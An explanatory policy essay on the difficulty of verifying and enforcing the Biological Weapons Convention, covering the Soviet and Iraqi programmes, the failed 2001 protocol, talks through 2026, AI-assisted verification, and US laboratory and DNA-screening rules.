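An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. When Soviet doctors presented the official account in the United States in 1988, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading campaigner against biological weapons, found it plausible.

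Four years later President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city. The team interviewed survivors and victims' families and mapped where each person had been. Nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that matched the wind's path from the military site on a single day, and farm animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria.

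The Sverdlovsk case offers evidence for both sides. The Soviet government kept up a false explanation for 13 years and persuaded some well-qualified people. But once scientists could visit the city, they found physical evidence strong enough to settle the question, even though the authorities had had years to remove it.

By the mid-1980s British and American intelligence agencies had collected much information about the Soviet programme, but it had not persuaded their leaders to act. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the work. His account persuaded Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush to confront the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and gave a broader account. Lacey cited the Soviet case as proof that governments need human sources to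 detect biological weapons, and the history supports him.

### The visits to Russia

Gorbachev agreed to let British and American experts into four Biopreparat institutes, and a joint team visited them in January 1991. Long negotiations over details such as access, team size and vaccinations had given the Soviet authorities time to clean the sites and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials kept the visitors out of certain laboratories, claiming that quarantine rules required it. At another, technicians admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said specialised milling machines were for grinding salt.

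The visitors could tell that much of what they heard was false by comparing these stories with Pasechnik's description. Alibek, who had taken part on the Soviet side, later confirmed the deception.

A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. The team found the derelict remains of the programme Nixon had closed, and claimed the United States was keeping them in reserve.

In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia signed a joint statement, the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Two months later a Russian commission examined Pasechnik's old institute. British and American observers asked the questions while the commission's members mostly watched. The commission concluded that nothing improper was going on, but the observers strongly disagreed. An outsider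 who read only the commission's finding would have been falsely reassured, which is what sceptics fear.

A British minister told the UK Parliament (1994) that experts had visited five Russian sites since the agreement, apparently including this institute. According to a later answer to the UK Parliament, the number was four, and the visits took place in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of the four sites, the teams found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing airborne particles, and space for weapon-filling equipment.

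Russia refused to open its military sites to visitors, though the more important work had taken place there. It also insisted on return visits to Western companies, which alarmed the American drug industry. New rules limited each visit to two days and defined sites so narrowly that a team could not enter a suspect building next door. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart about the process but received no reply, and the process lapsed.

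### How much the view proves

The Soviet programme shows that a government could break an unverified ban for almost two decades without anyone proving it. The BWC had no inspectors, so the programme was not a failure of verification, as people sometimes claim. The visits of the 1990s are a better test of verification, and their results were mixed. Inspectors found incriminating evidence despite the clean-ups, but they knew from defectors which sites to visit and which explanations to doubt. They never found conclusive proof, more because Russian officials kept them out of the places where they would have looked for it than because of the nature of biology.

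The programme's scale also helped them. Large weapons programmes leave stockpiles, test equipment and unusual buildings, and they employ thousands of people who might talk. According to Paxton, peaceful and military work become easier to tell apart as a state moves from research towards a finished weapon. A small team at an early stage might leave none of these signs, and production equipment has shrunk since the Soviet period. The case against verification is therefore much stronger for small programmes than for the large state programmes the BWC's drafters had in mind.

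Leonard's position at the hearing fits this record better than Lacey's. He accepted that biological inspections were much harder than nuclear ones and could not give high confidence, but denied that this made them worthless. Nuclear inspections also have large gaps, especially at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. But the IAEA can reach its "broader conclusion" about a whole country, while no biological inspectorate could justify such a conclusion about even one large state.

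National intelligence, which Lacey preferred, has weaknesses too. The introduction to the NTI collection cites a study of the 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. The study concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one, so about two in five of the suspicions were probably wrong. Visits can sometimes correct such mistakes. Russia claimed that a British company in Liverpool was making anthrax, but when a Russian team visited in 1994, the company showed that it had only packaged a vaccine made elsewhere.

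American policy has since become less clear. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Fluegel found both enthusiasm and scepticism among specialists, but none expected AI to solve the verification problem alone. By December he had seen no further action from the administration. Software might detect suspicious purchases or publications sooner than an analyst would, but it could not give inspectors access to a closed military laboratory.

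Other governments considered the same technical problems in 2001 and reached a different conclusion. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that in the two days before Mahley spoke, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed the chairman's draft as the basis for an agreement. Mahley acknowledged that these governments thought the protocol worth having despite its flaws.

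## The view that governments chose not to verify the biological ban

The political explanation is that the BWC has no inspectors because the most powerful governments never wanted them enough to accept the drawbacks, which included opening their own laboratories to foreigners. Supporters of this view need to show only that governments repeatedly turned down checks that would have worked to some degree, not that biological inspections are easy.

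### Why the treaty began without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and diplomats usually dealt with the two together. In August 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological warfare in a working paper. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) also traces the BWC's article on helping victims of an attack to this paper. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale, and many governments would not give them up without verification. Fewer governments relied on biological weapons, so a ban on those could go ahead sooner.

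Britain presented a full draft in July 1969. According to Hansard's *Chemical and biological warfare*, the government told Parliament that the draft would ban production and possession as well as use. But the minister responsible, Fred Mulley, did not think anyone could verify it. Feakes (2023), in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, quotes him telling the disarmament committee in Geneva that verification in the normal sense was "simply not possible in the field of biological warfare". Mulley gave the reasons that sceptics still give: peaceful and hostile agents look alike, and a large garage has enough room for production. (Daniel Feakes heads the BWC's support unit.)

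The treaty's own sponsor thus held the technical view, but the British draft contained one kind of check. A country that believed an enemy had used biological weapons against it could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. Mulley's objection mostly does not apply to such investigations, because investigators start with sick people and contaminated ground and do not have to find a hidden laboratory first. Feakes notes that the text agreed in 1971 was weaker than Britain's on investigations of use, and that attempts to repair such weaknesses at the UN that year failed. Under that text, members could complain only to the Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. In the 1980s governments gave the Secretary-General a procedure for investigating alleged use, but outside the treaty.

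American policy had changed between the two drafts. On 25 November 1969, in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and would support the aims of the British draft. The usual explanation is that his advisers saw little military use in the weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Because it had decided to disarm anyway, it lost nothing by signing an unverified treaty. Holding out for inspections would have meant a long argument with the Soviet Union, which had resisted foreign inspectors on its territory since the 1940s.

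*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, questions whether Nixon's government thought the weapons were useless, since secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale. The reviewer finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to mislead poorer countries into thinking the weapons were not worth the effort, because they could serve as a cheap substitute for an atomic bomb. The reviewer also mentions the criticism Nixon faced over the use of herbicides in Vietnam. All these motives favoured a quick public gesture, which could be made without inspectors.

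The strongest evidence for the political view may be a comparison with the NPT, which American and Soviet negotiators shaped within a few years of the BWC. They made inspections compulsory in the NPT, but only for countries without nuclear weapons. The BWC applies the same rules to every member, so any inspectors would have had as much right to enter American and Soviet laboratories as anyone else's. The superpowers therefore insisted on verification only when they were exempt from it. This does not rule out the technical explanation, since nuclear inspectors also had something easier to count, and Mulley seems to have meant what he said.

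Some governments complained from the start. Feakes writes that several important states stayed out of the convention because of its weaknesses, and France, for one, did not join until 1984. At the first review conference, in 1980, Sweden led an effort to create a standing consultative committee. Members agreed only that any of them could call a meeting of experts. According to a document prepared for that conference, the convention relied on "national rather than on international means of verification". In practice, each government had to judge the others' compliance using its own intelligence services, if it had any. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), found that this was still the case and thought a collective judgement would be an improvement, "if it were ever to become politically acceptable".

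### What government experts concluded in 1993

In 1991, as the Cold War ended, members asked the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993, and its *Report* (1993) lists the 21 measures that delegations suggested.

| Category | Measures |
|---|---|
| Monitoring information | Following scientific publications; following legislation; data on transfers and production; sharing information between governments |
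| Exchanging data | Declarations; notifications |
| Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; surveillance from the ground |
| Inspection from outside the site | Sampling; observation; auditing of records |
| Exchange visits | Visits under international arrangements |
| Inspection on site | Interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing of records; sampling; medical examination |
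| Continuous monitoring | Instruments; resident staff |

The experts judged each measure on criteria that included how well it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost and whether it would expose commercial secrets. They agreed that no single measure could establish whether a state was breaking the convention.

The experts then examined five combinations of measures, one of which joined declarations and shared information with satellite images and visual inspection. Measures can strengthen each other because a declaration gives inspectors something to check, while the prospect of a visit gives a government a reason to declare truthfully. The experts found that some combinations achieved more than the total of what each measure could achieve separately. Other limitations remained, and some combinations made them worse.

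Governments also ran a few trial inspections. The Netherlands and Canada held one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. Because the hosts were willing participants, the trials provide little evidence about inspecting a host with something to hide.

The experts finally concluded, by consensus, that some of the measures would help to strengthen the convention. They said the measures could increase confidence in compliance to varying degrees, a much weaker claim than that they could reliably detect violations. Many of the measures also depended on agreed lists of agents, which the experts thought would be hard to draw up, and they left this basic problem unsolved. Still, governments on opposite sides of the later argument had agreed that inspections could be of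 some use. In 2001 the American negotiators were in effect disputing whether that limited use was worth the trouble, which was partly a political judgement.

### The protocol that failed

Members began to negotiate a legally binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 their working draft had 23 articles and, by Feakes's count, 1,100 pairs of square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. The Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, who had also led VEREX, then wrote his own compromise text.

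Tóth's text would have created an organisation much like the one for chemical weapons, with a conference of all members, a smaller executive council and a staff of inspectors. Each year members would have declared six kinds of activity or site, including biodefence programmes, laboratories with the highest level of containment and vaccine factories. Inspectors would have checked the declarations by visiting sites chosen at random. They could also have visited to clear up a doubtful declaration, or to give technical help at a government's invitation.

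A member that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation, either in the area of a suspected attack or at a suspected weapons site, but the executive council could have stopped it. A site investigation needed the approval of a majority of the council members who voted, while an investigation of a suspected attack could go ahead more easily. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. That council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. On a biological council of the same size, 21 votes would have been enough to stop a site investigation.

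If the investigators found a violation, the council could recommend measures to the conference of members. According to the Arms Control Association, it could also take cases of "particular gravity and urgency" straight to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council.

The American rejection in July 2001 ended the talks, and the negotiators could not agree on a report of their final session. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed closing the negotiating group, and the conference adjourned for a year. The drug industry's fear of losing its secrets had influenced the American government.

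In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and had set up a small production plant in Nevada with equipment bought on the open market. The agencies used harmless bacteria and described the projects as defensive, but the United States had left them out of its yearly reports to other BWC members. Supporters of the protocol saw this secrecy as a motive for the United States to reject inspections. But the Nevada project also supports the case made by sceptics of verification, because it tested whether a small team could build such a plant unnoticed, and apparently it could.

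Several states besides the United States objected to Tóth's text, though people often describe the United States as the only obstacle. The Acronym Institute recorded the first reactions that spring. Brazil, Chile and South Africa welcomed the text, while China, Iran, Libya and Pakistan were more critical. Russia found "many positive points" but also some positions it could not accept. China objected to the rules on declarations, on visits to clarify them and on how the council would decide on investigations, which together made up most of the verification system. The states that later backed the text accepted it only as a basis for agreement. The talks might well have failed, or produced a weaker agreement, even if the United States had stayed.

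### How inspectors exposed Iraq's programme

Under the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991, after the Council called on it to do so. It denied having biological weapons, and that August it admitted only to some military research. Inspectors visited Al Hakam, an isolated and well-guarded plant in the desert, where the managers said they made animal feed. The inspectors doubted this but could not prove anything for more than three years.

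The breakthrough came from purchase records. Bacteria need a nutrient mixture called growth medium, and hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988. Its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted them at least

39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years

The medium keeps for only a few years, and much of it had arrived in large drums rather than the small containers hospitals usually buy. Iraq could account for about 22 tonnes. Its officials said the other 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed them in 1991.

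Living organisms multiply, which makes them hard to account for, but UNSCOM had found that inspectors could draw up a balance for growth medium instead, much as the IAEA does for plutonium. They also needed far less precision than the IAEA, because even if they had underestimated hospital demand by a factor of ten, Iraq would still have bought almost 20 years' supply of the medium.

In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably bought the material for weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August. Iraq then acknowledged that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. Inspectors had therefore obtained the main admission before Kamel defected, whereas defectors had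 exposed the Soviet programme. In 1996 the inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam.

One objection is that UNSCOM had powers that no government would grant voluntarily. Its inspectors could enter any site without notice and fly surveillance aircraft over the country, and Iraq could not freely sell its oil until they were satisfied. Even with these powers, they took four years. This is a good objection, but it applies less to the growth medium than to the rest of the investigation, because the key evidence came from sales records and hospital statistics. VEREX had already listed data on transfers among its measures, and an ordinary inspectorate could collect such data if exporting countries cooperated. But it could not use the threat of continued sanctions to make a government explain a discrepancy, and a smaller programme would leave a smaller discrepancy.

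Inspectors also did better than intelligence agencies when they returned to Iraq in November 2002. They found no sign of a revived biological programme. The American government insisted that Iraq was making germs in mobile laboratories, a claim that relied heavily on one Iraqi informant in Germany, who had made the story up. After the invasion, American investigators found no such laboratories and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s.

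### A dual-use industry that accepts inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to what governments will accept in peacetime. It took effect in 1997, has 193 members and covers an industry that makes medicines, plastics and pesticides. Like the BWC, it bans weapons by purpose. But it also sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their civilian uses:

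- Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, which members may make only in very small amounts.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals that companies use on a modest scale but that could be turned into weapons.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that now goes into plastics. Companies declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes.

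Members also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, even if none of these is on a list. Inspectors visit these plants because their equipment might also make more dangerous chemicals. Vaccine plants and breweries raise a similar concern, but governments that rejected biological inspections as uninformative have accepted inspections of these chemical plants since the 1990s.

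Chemical inspections are also infrequent. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, with roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection. At that rate, if all sites were treated alike, each would be inspected about once every 21 years. The American complaint in 2001 that random visits would rarely reach a guilty site therefore also applies to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had ratified four years earlier.

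One political difference is that chemical companies helped work out the inspection rules, and the American industry association campaigned for ratification. There are also technical differences, since a threshold of 200 tonnes is meaningful only for a substance that cannot multiply. The two treaties overlap on toxins, which are poisons that living things make but that, like other chemicals, cannot multiply. Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty lists two of them, ricin and saxitoxin. Governments have thus accepted declarations and inspections for a small part of what the BWC covers.

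The chemical inspectors' record also has serious gaps. In 2017 they confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, and the next year Britain accused Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 and left part of its programme out of its declaration. Routine visits to industry uncovered neither problem. Governments can also be unwilling to use strong inspection powers they have agreed to. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, and the rules make such a demand difficult to block, but no member has ever made one.

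### The talks since 2022

For two decades after 2001, BWC members discussed national laws, laboratory safety and similar subjects but did not negotiate on verification. The working group they set up in December 2022 reopened the question. Dando and Whitby (2024) quote a statement that no issue would be "off the table", including verification and legally binding measures. The group's mandate, set out in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025), is to strengthen the convention in all its aspects while avoiding harm to science and economic development. Kazakhstan (2024) submitted the draft statute of an International Agency for Biological Security, with a conference of members and an executive council like those of the 2001 text.

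Little followed President Trump's promise of an AI verification system in September 2025, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by an analyst who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years. The promise had seemed to remove the oldest obstacle to verification, and Fluegel reports that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant". But Trump had spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it, and his government published no plan. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, suggested at a lunchtime event in Geneva that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it with AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would test such a system or keep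 it trustworthy, the officials avoided the question.

The formal talks went no better. The working group failed to finish its report, and the following week Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was supposed to act on it. The draft report proposed another working group, only on compliance and verification, which could develop measures for "detecting and deterring non-compliance". After three years of talks, members had not agreed even to set up this group.

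Members scheduled three more week-long sessions for 2026. In August, delegates moved into small groups to look for compromises and made most of their progress on scientific review, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The last session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he listed a way to verify compliance among the things the convention still lacks. He asked members to agree on a report that week so that the review conference in 2027 could adopt it. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* lists "a path towards strengthening compliance and verification" among the subjects still under discussion. When the session opened, members had not agreed on inspections or on a date for negotiating them.

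These years support the political explanation. The United States caused the decisive break in 2001, but Russia stopped the meeting in December 2025, less than three months after praising the American proposal. The consensus rule allows any member to stop a meeting in this way.

### What AI could add to verification

Smith and colleagues think AI could search scientific papers, satellite images and the yearly reports for anomalies worth investigating. A language model can already turn scanned forms into data that analysts can compare, and detect when a laboratory listed in one year's report is missing from the next. Few people now read the reports closely enough to catch this. If governments shared their trade records, AI could also do what UNSCOM did with growth medium, but continuously and for many products.

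Rare violations create a statistical problem, however. Suppose software screens 10,000 sites, five of which do weapons work. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the guilty sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The share of flagged sites that are guilty is then

(5 × 0.9) ÷ (5 × 0.9 + 9,995 × 0.01) ≈ 4 per cent

About 96% of flagged sites would be innocent, so a flag alone could not justify an accusation. Flags would still help inspectors by cutting the number of sites to visit from 10,000 to about 104. AI could therefore address part of the American complaint about random visits, but only if inspectors had the right to make the visits.

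Nobody knows what the true error rates would be, either. Historians have confirmed only a couple of dozen state weapons programmes since 1915, and most predate the digital records the software would search. More capable models will not increase the number of past programmes available for testing. Smith and colleagues add that much of the available data is incomplete and easy to misread.

Governments would also have to trust the system. If an American model accused a Chinese laboratory, China would probably question the data and the model, and it might have good grounds. IAEA analysts use software to review surveillance video, but their agency can send someone to look, and its board hears the state's reply. Smith and colleagues point out that the BWC has no institution to assess an AI system's findings, hear objections to them or act on them, and warn that such findings could deepen disagreements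 between members.

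## Who has to be watched: laboratories, companies and individuals

A third explanation for the weakness of biological rules is that there are too many actors to watch. In the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities once limited to state programmes are reaching new actors as AI improves, DNA gets cheaper and laboratories automate. Giordano likewise thinks that non-state groups can now work across borders to assemble the pieces of a capability that used to be centralised.

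The number of actors depends on what one counts. The nuclear figure below is for 2024, and the count of AI tools comes from a survey described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Most of the other figures are rough because no international body collects them.

| What to count | Rough number | Who keeps a list |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations where the IAEA carried out checks | A little over 1,300 | The IAEA |
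| Laboratories at the highest level of containment (BSL-4) | About 50 in operation | Academic researchers |
| Laboratories one level down (BSL-3) | Probably more than 3,000 | No official body |
| American organisations registered to hold the most dangerous pathogens | About 230 | The US government |
| Companies that sell synthetic DNA | Dozens to a few hundred, depending on the definition | A trade group, for its own members |
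| AI tools for biology | 1,107, in 76 countries | Researchers, in one survey |
| People who could build a virus from its genetic sequence | Probably tens of thousands | Nobody |

The last figure is little more than a guess. If 1,000 people a year worldwide finished a doctorate that taught them the techniques, and each stayed capable for 30 years, there would be 30,000 capable people.

There are roughly as many high-containment laboratories as nuclear sites, and chemical weapons inspectors already oversee more sites than that by visiting a small share of them each year. So the number of laboratories does not by itself rule out inspections. The bigger problem is that a list of these laboratories would miss many possible sites, because containment exists to protect staff and neighbours, and somebody who doesn't care about their safety can work elsewhere.

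The IAEA can ignore the many people who know how a nuclear bomb works, because they have no plutonium. The number of actors to watch therefore depends largely on the nature of the material, and is not really a separate explanation for why enforcement is hard. Inspectors can watch the few who control a chokepoint if one exists, but otherwise they have to worry about everyone with the right skills.

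### What governments owe each other

The BWC binds governments and applies to everyone else only through national law. In April 2004, soon after A. Q. Khan's nuclear network was exposed, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state, including those outside the BWC, to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups, and to control related materials.

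A committee of the Council collects reports from governments and helps match those that need assistance with those that offer it. It does not inspect laboratories and has no penalties of its own. Giordano calls the resolution a promise to build legal capacity, not a framework for governing laboratories, and notes that states carry it out unevenly. He would like BWC members to agree on more specific benchmarks, for example on licensing laboratories and overseeing high-containment sites.

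Export controls have a similar gap. About 40 governments coordinate their controls on pathogens, toxins and equipment through the Australia Group, but membership is voluntary and limited. Giordano adds that much of what matters now crosses borders as data, including genetic sequences, laboratory protocols and orders to remote "cloud" laboratories.

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive can inspect any laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens or genetically modified organisms, regardless of who funds the work, and can prosecute. The United States relies mainly on conditions attached to research grants. This approach also matters abroad because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

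### American rules follow the money

The table compares the main American rules on laboratory research. NIH (2026) describes the biosafety requirements, and the last row comes from the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

| Rule | Who is covered | Who reports | Who checks | Penalty | Privately funded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
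| NIH biosafety guidelines, 1976 | Institutions with NIH support that work with engineered DNA | The institution, after accidents and violations | Mainly its own biosafety committee | Loss of NIH funding | Exempt, unless the institution also has NIH support |
| Select agent rules, 1996 and 2002 | Almost anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin | The holder | Federal inspectors; the FBI vets staff | Fines and prison | Covered |
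| Dual-use research policies, 2012–2024 | Mainly federally funded work, at first with 15 listed agents | The researcher | A committee at the institution, and the funding agency | Loss of funding | Mostly exempt |
| High-risk research policy, July 2026 | Researchers and institutions with federal life sciences funding | The researcher and the institution, in signed statements | A panel at the institution, the funding agency and a new national review body | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion | Institutions with federal funding must report it; others are "strongly encouraged" to apply equivalent oversight |

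Scientists started the oldest of these systems. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. The following February about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, under containment that matched its estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

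As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. It helped that few laboratories had mastered the technique, that most depended on public grants, and that many of the leading researchers knew each other. All three conditions are less true of today's much larger field.

NIH turned the Asilomar conclusions into guidelines in 1976. Each institution has to set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside, to review experiments. The committee knows the work and can act quickly, but most of its members usually work for the institution they are supposed to check. A company without NIH money can ignore the guidelines, though many follow them voluntarily. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including those without NIH money.

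In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines. NIH says the draft would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered DNA, and that each institution would need the agency's approval every four years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents the change as a way to include all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research. The requirements would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

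The select agent rules are the main exception to the American reliance on grants. In 1995 a man in Ohio used a false letterhead to obtain plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded by regulating shipments of listed pathogens, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended the rules to possession. Because the rules work from a list, the government knows which organisations hold these agents and can send inspectors, who can establish a violation without judging anyone's purpose. However, a new and dangerous organism may not be on the list.

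### The dispute over bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that somebody might copy the work.

NIH had paid for both studies. American rules had not required anyone to decide beforehand whether the possible benefits justified the danger, so the main argument started only when the papers were ready for publication. In December an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details. The next month leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted a year. The board changed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full.

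The board could only advise, but the Dutch government could treat the paper as an export of sensitive technology. It told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his manuscript to a foreign journal. He applied under protest and received one. This was an early example of how awkwardly controls on goods fit research that mainly produces information.

The United States responded with a policy on "dual-use research of concern", which covered seven kinds of experiment with 15 agents. From 2014 to 2017 it paused funding for some work on influenza and two coronaviruses, then replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews, which covered very few projects. Critics said that the definitions were too narrow and that the public learned little about the decisions.

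### The order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end or suspend support for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such research, according to its *Implementation Update*. In June NIH ended support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest, according to a University of Maine summary.

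The permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that has, or is substantially likely to have, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's protection and re-creating an extinct pathogen.

Before applying for funding, a researcher must state in writing whether a project meets, or might meet, the definition. Any project that might meet it first goes to a panel of at least five experts at the researcher's institution. If the funding agency is considering the project, a single national body then reviews it, normally within 90 days. A researcher whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and tell the agency within 24 hours.

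Each year, the national body may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that deny any such risk. A researcher who wrongly denies a risk therefore has at least a three-in-four chance of avoiding a random audit, and the audits cover statements, not laboratories.

Whistleblowers may worry a dishonest institution more. The policy tells agencies to make grant recipients confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from fraud. The Act also lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Insiders exposed the Soviet weapons programme, so it makes sense to give them a reason to come forward.

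Many scientists dislike the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said that it could prove either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The site reports that about half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to prepare for outbreaks.

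Much of the uncertainty comes from dropping the list of agents, which the government describes as a move to a "risk-based approach". The new definition is broad, like the BWC's general purpose criterion, and reasonable people may disagree about whether a given experiment breaks the rule. A researcher who risks losing five years of funding will probably avoid doubtful experiments.

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the paused projects were to stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to publish their guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels.

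The policy places few limits on two large areas, work done without federal funding and purely computational research. A company that takes no federal money can legally continue banned work unless another law forbids it, though doing so may count against the company if it later applies for a grant. The policy states that stopping such work everywhere would require legislation. Computational research, including AI models that design biological agents, is not banned unless a country or institution of concern is involved. The rules apply once a federally funded researcher plans to make a designed agent in a laboratory.

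### Screening DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene rarely has to extract it from an organism, because companies make DNA from a sequence sent over the internet and mail it to the customer. In 2002 researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from such DNA, which showed that locking up samples of a virus could not fully control access to it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that this result led companies to start working to prevent misuse.

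To screen an order, the company uses software to compare it with the sequences of dangerous organisms, and checks who the customer is. If the order matches, an expert reviews it and may ask the customer to explain it. A vaccine laboratory, for example, will usually have a legitimate reason for ordering such a sequence.

Screening DNA orders is an attempt to create a chokepoint. A trade group of a few dozen companies has long estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the gene synthesis market, so watching suppliers should be far easier than watching all their customers. Suppliers also already know what each customer wants to buy. But biologists can copy DNA once they have it, so screening controls only the first purchase.

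American screening was voluntary for most of its history. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) directed federal agencies to make their grant recipients buy only from companies that screened. The order of May 2025 called for a revised version within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, was still asking the White House whether one existed. The revised version appeared on 5 November 2026, 18 months after the order.

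The new policy is meant to replace companies' own assurances with outside checks. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test screening services against them, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders to the federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so they should all apply by October 2027.

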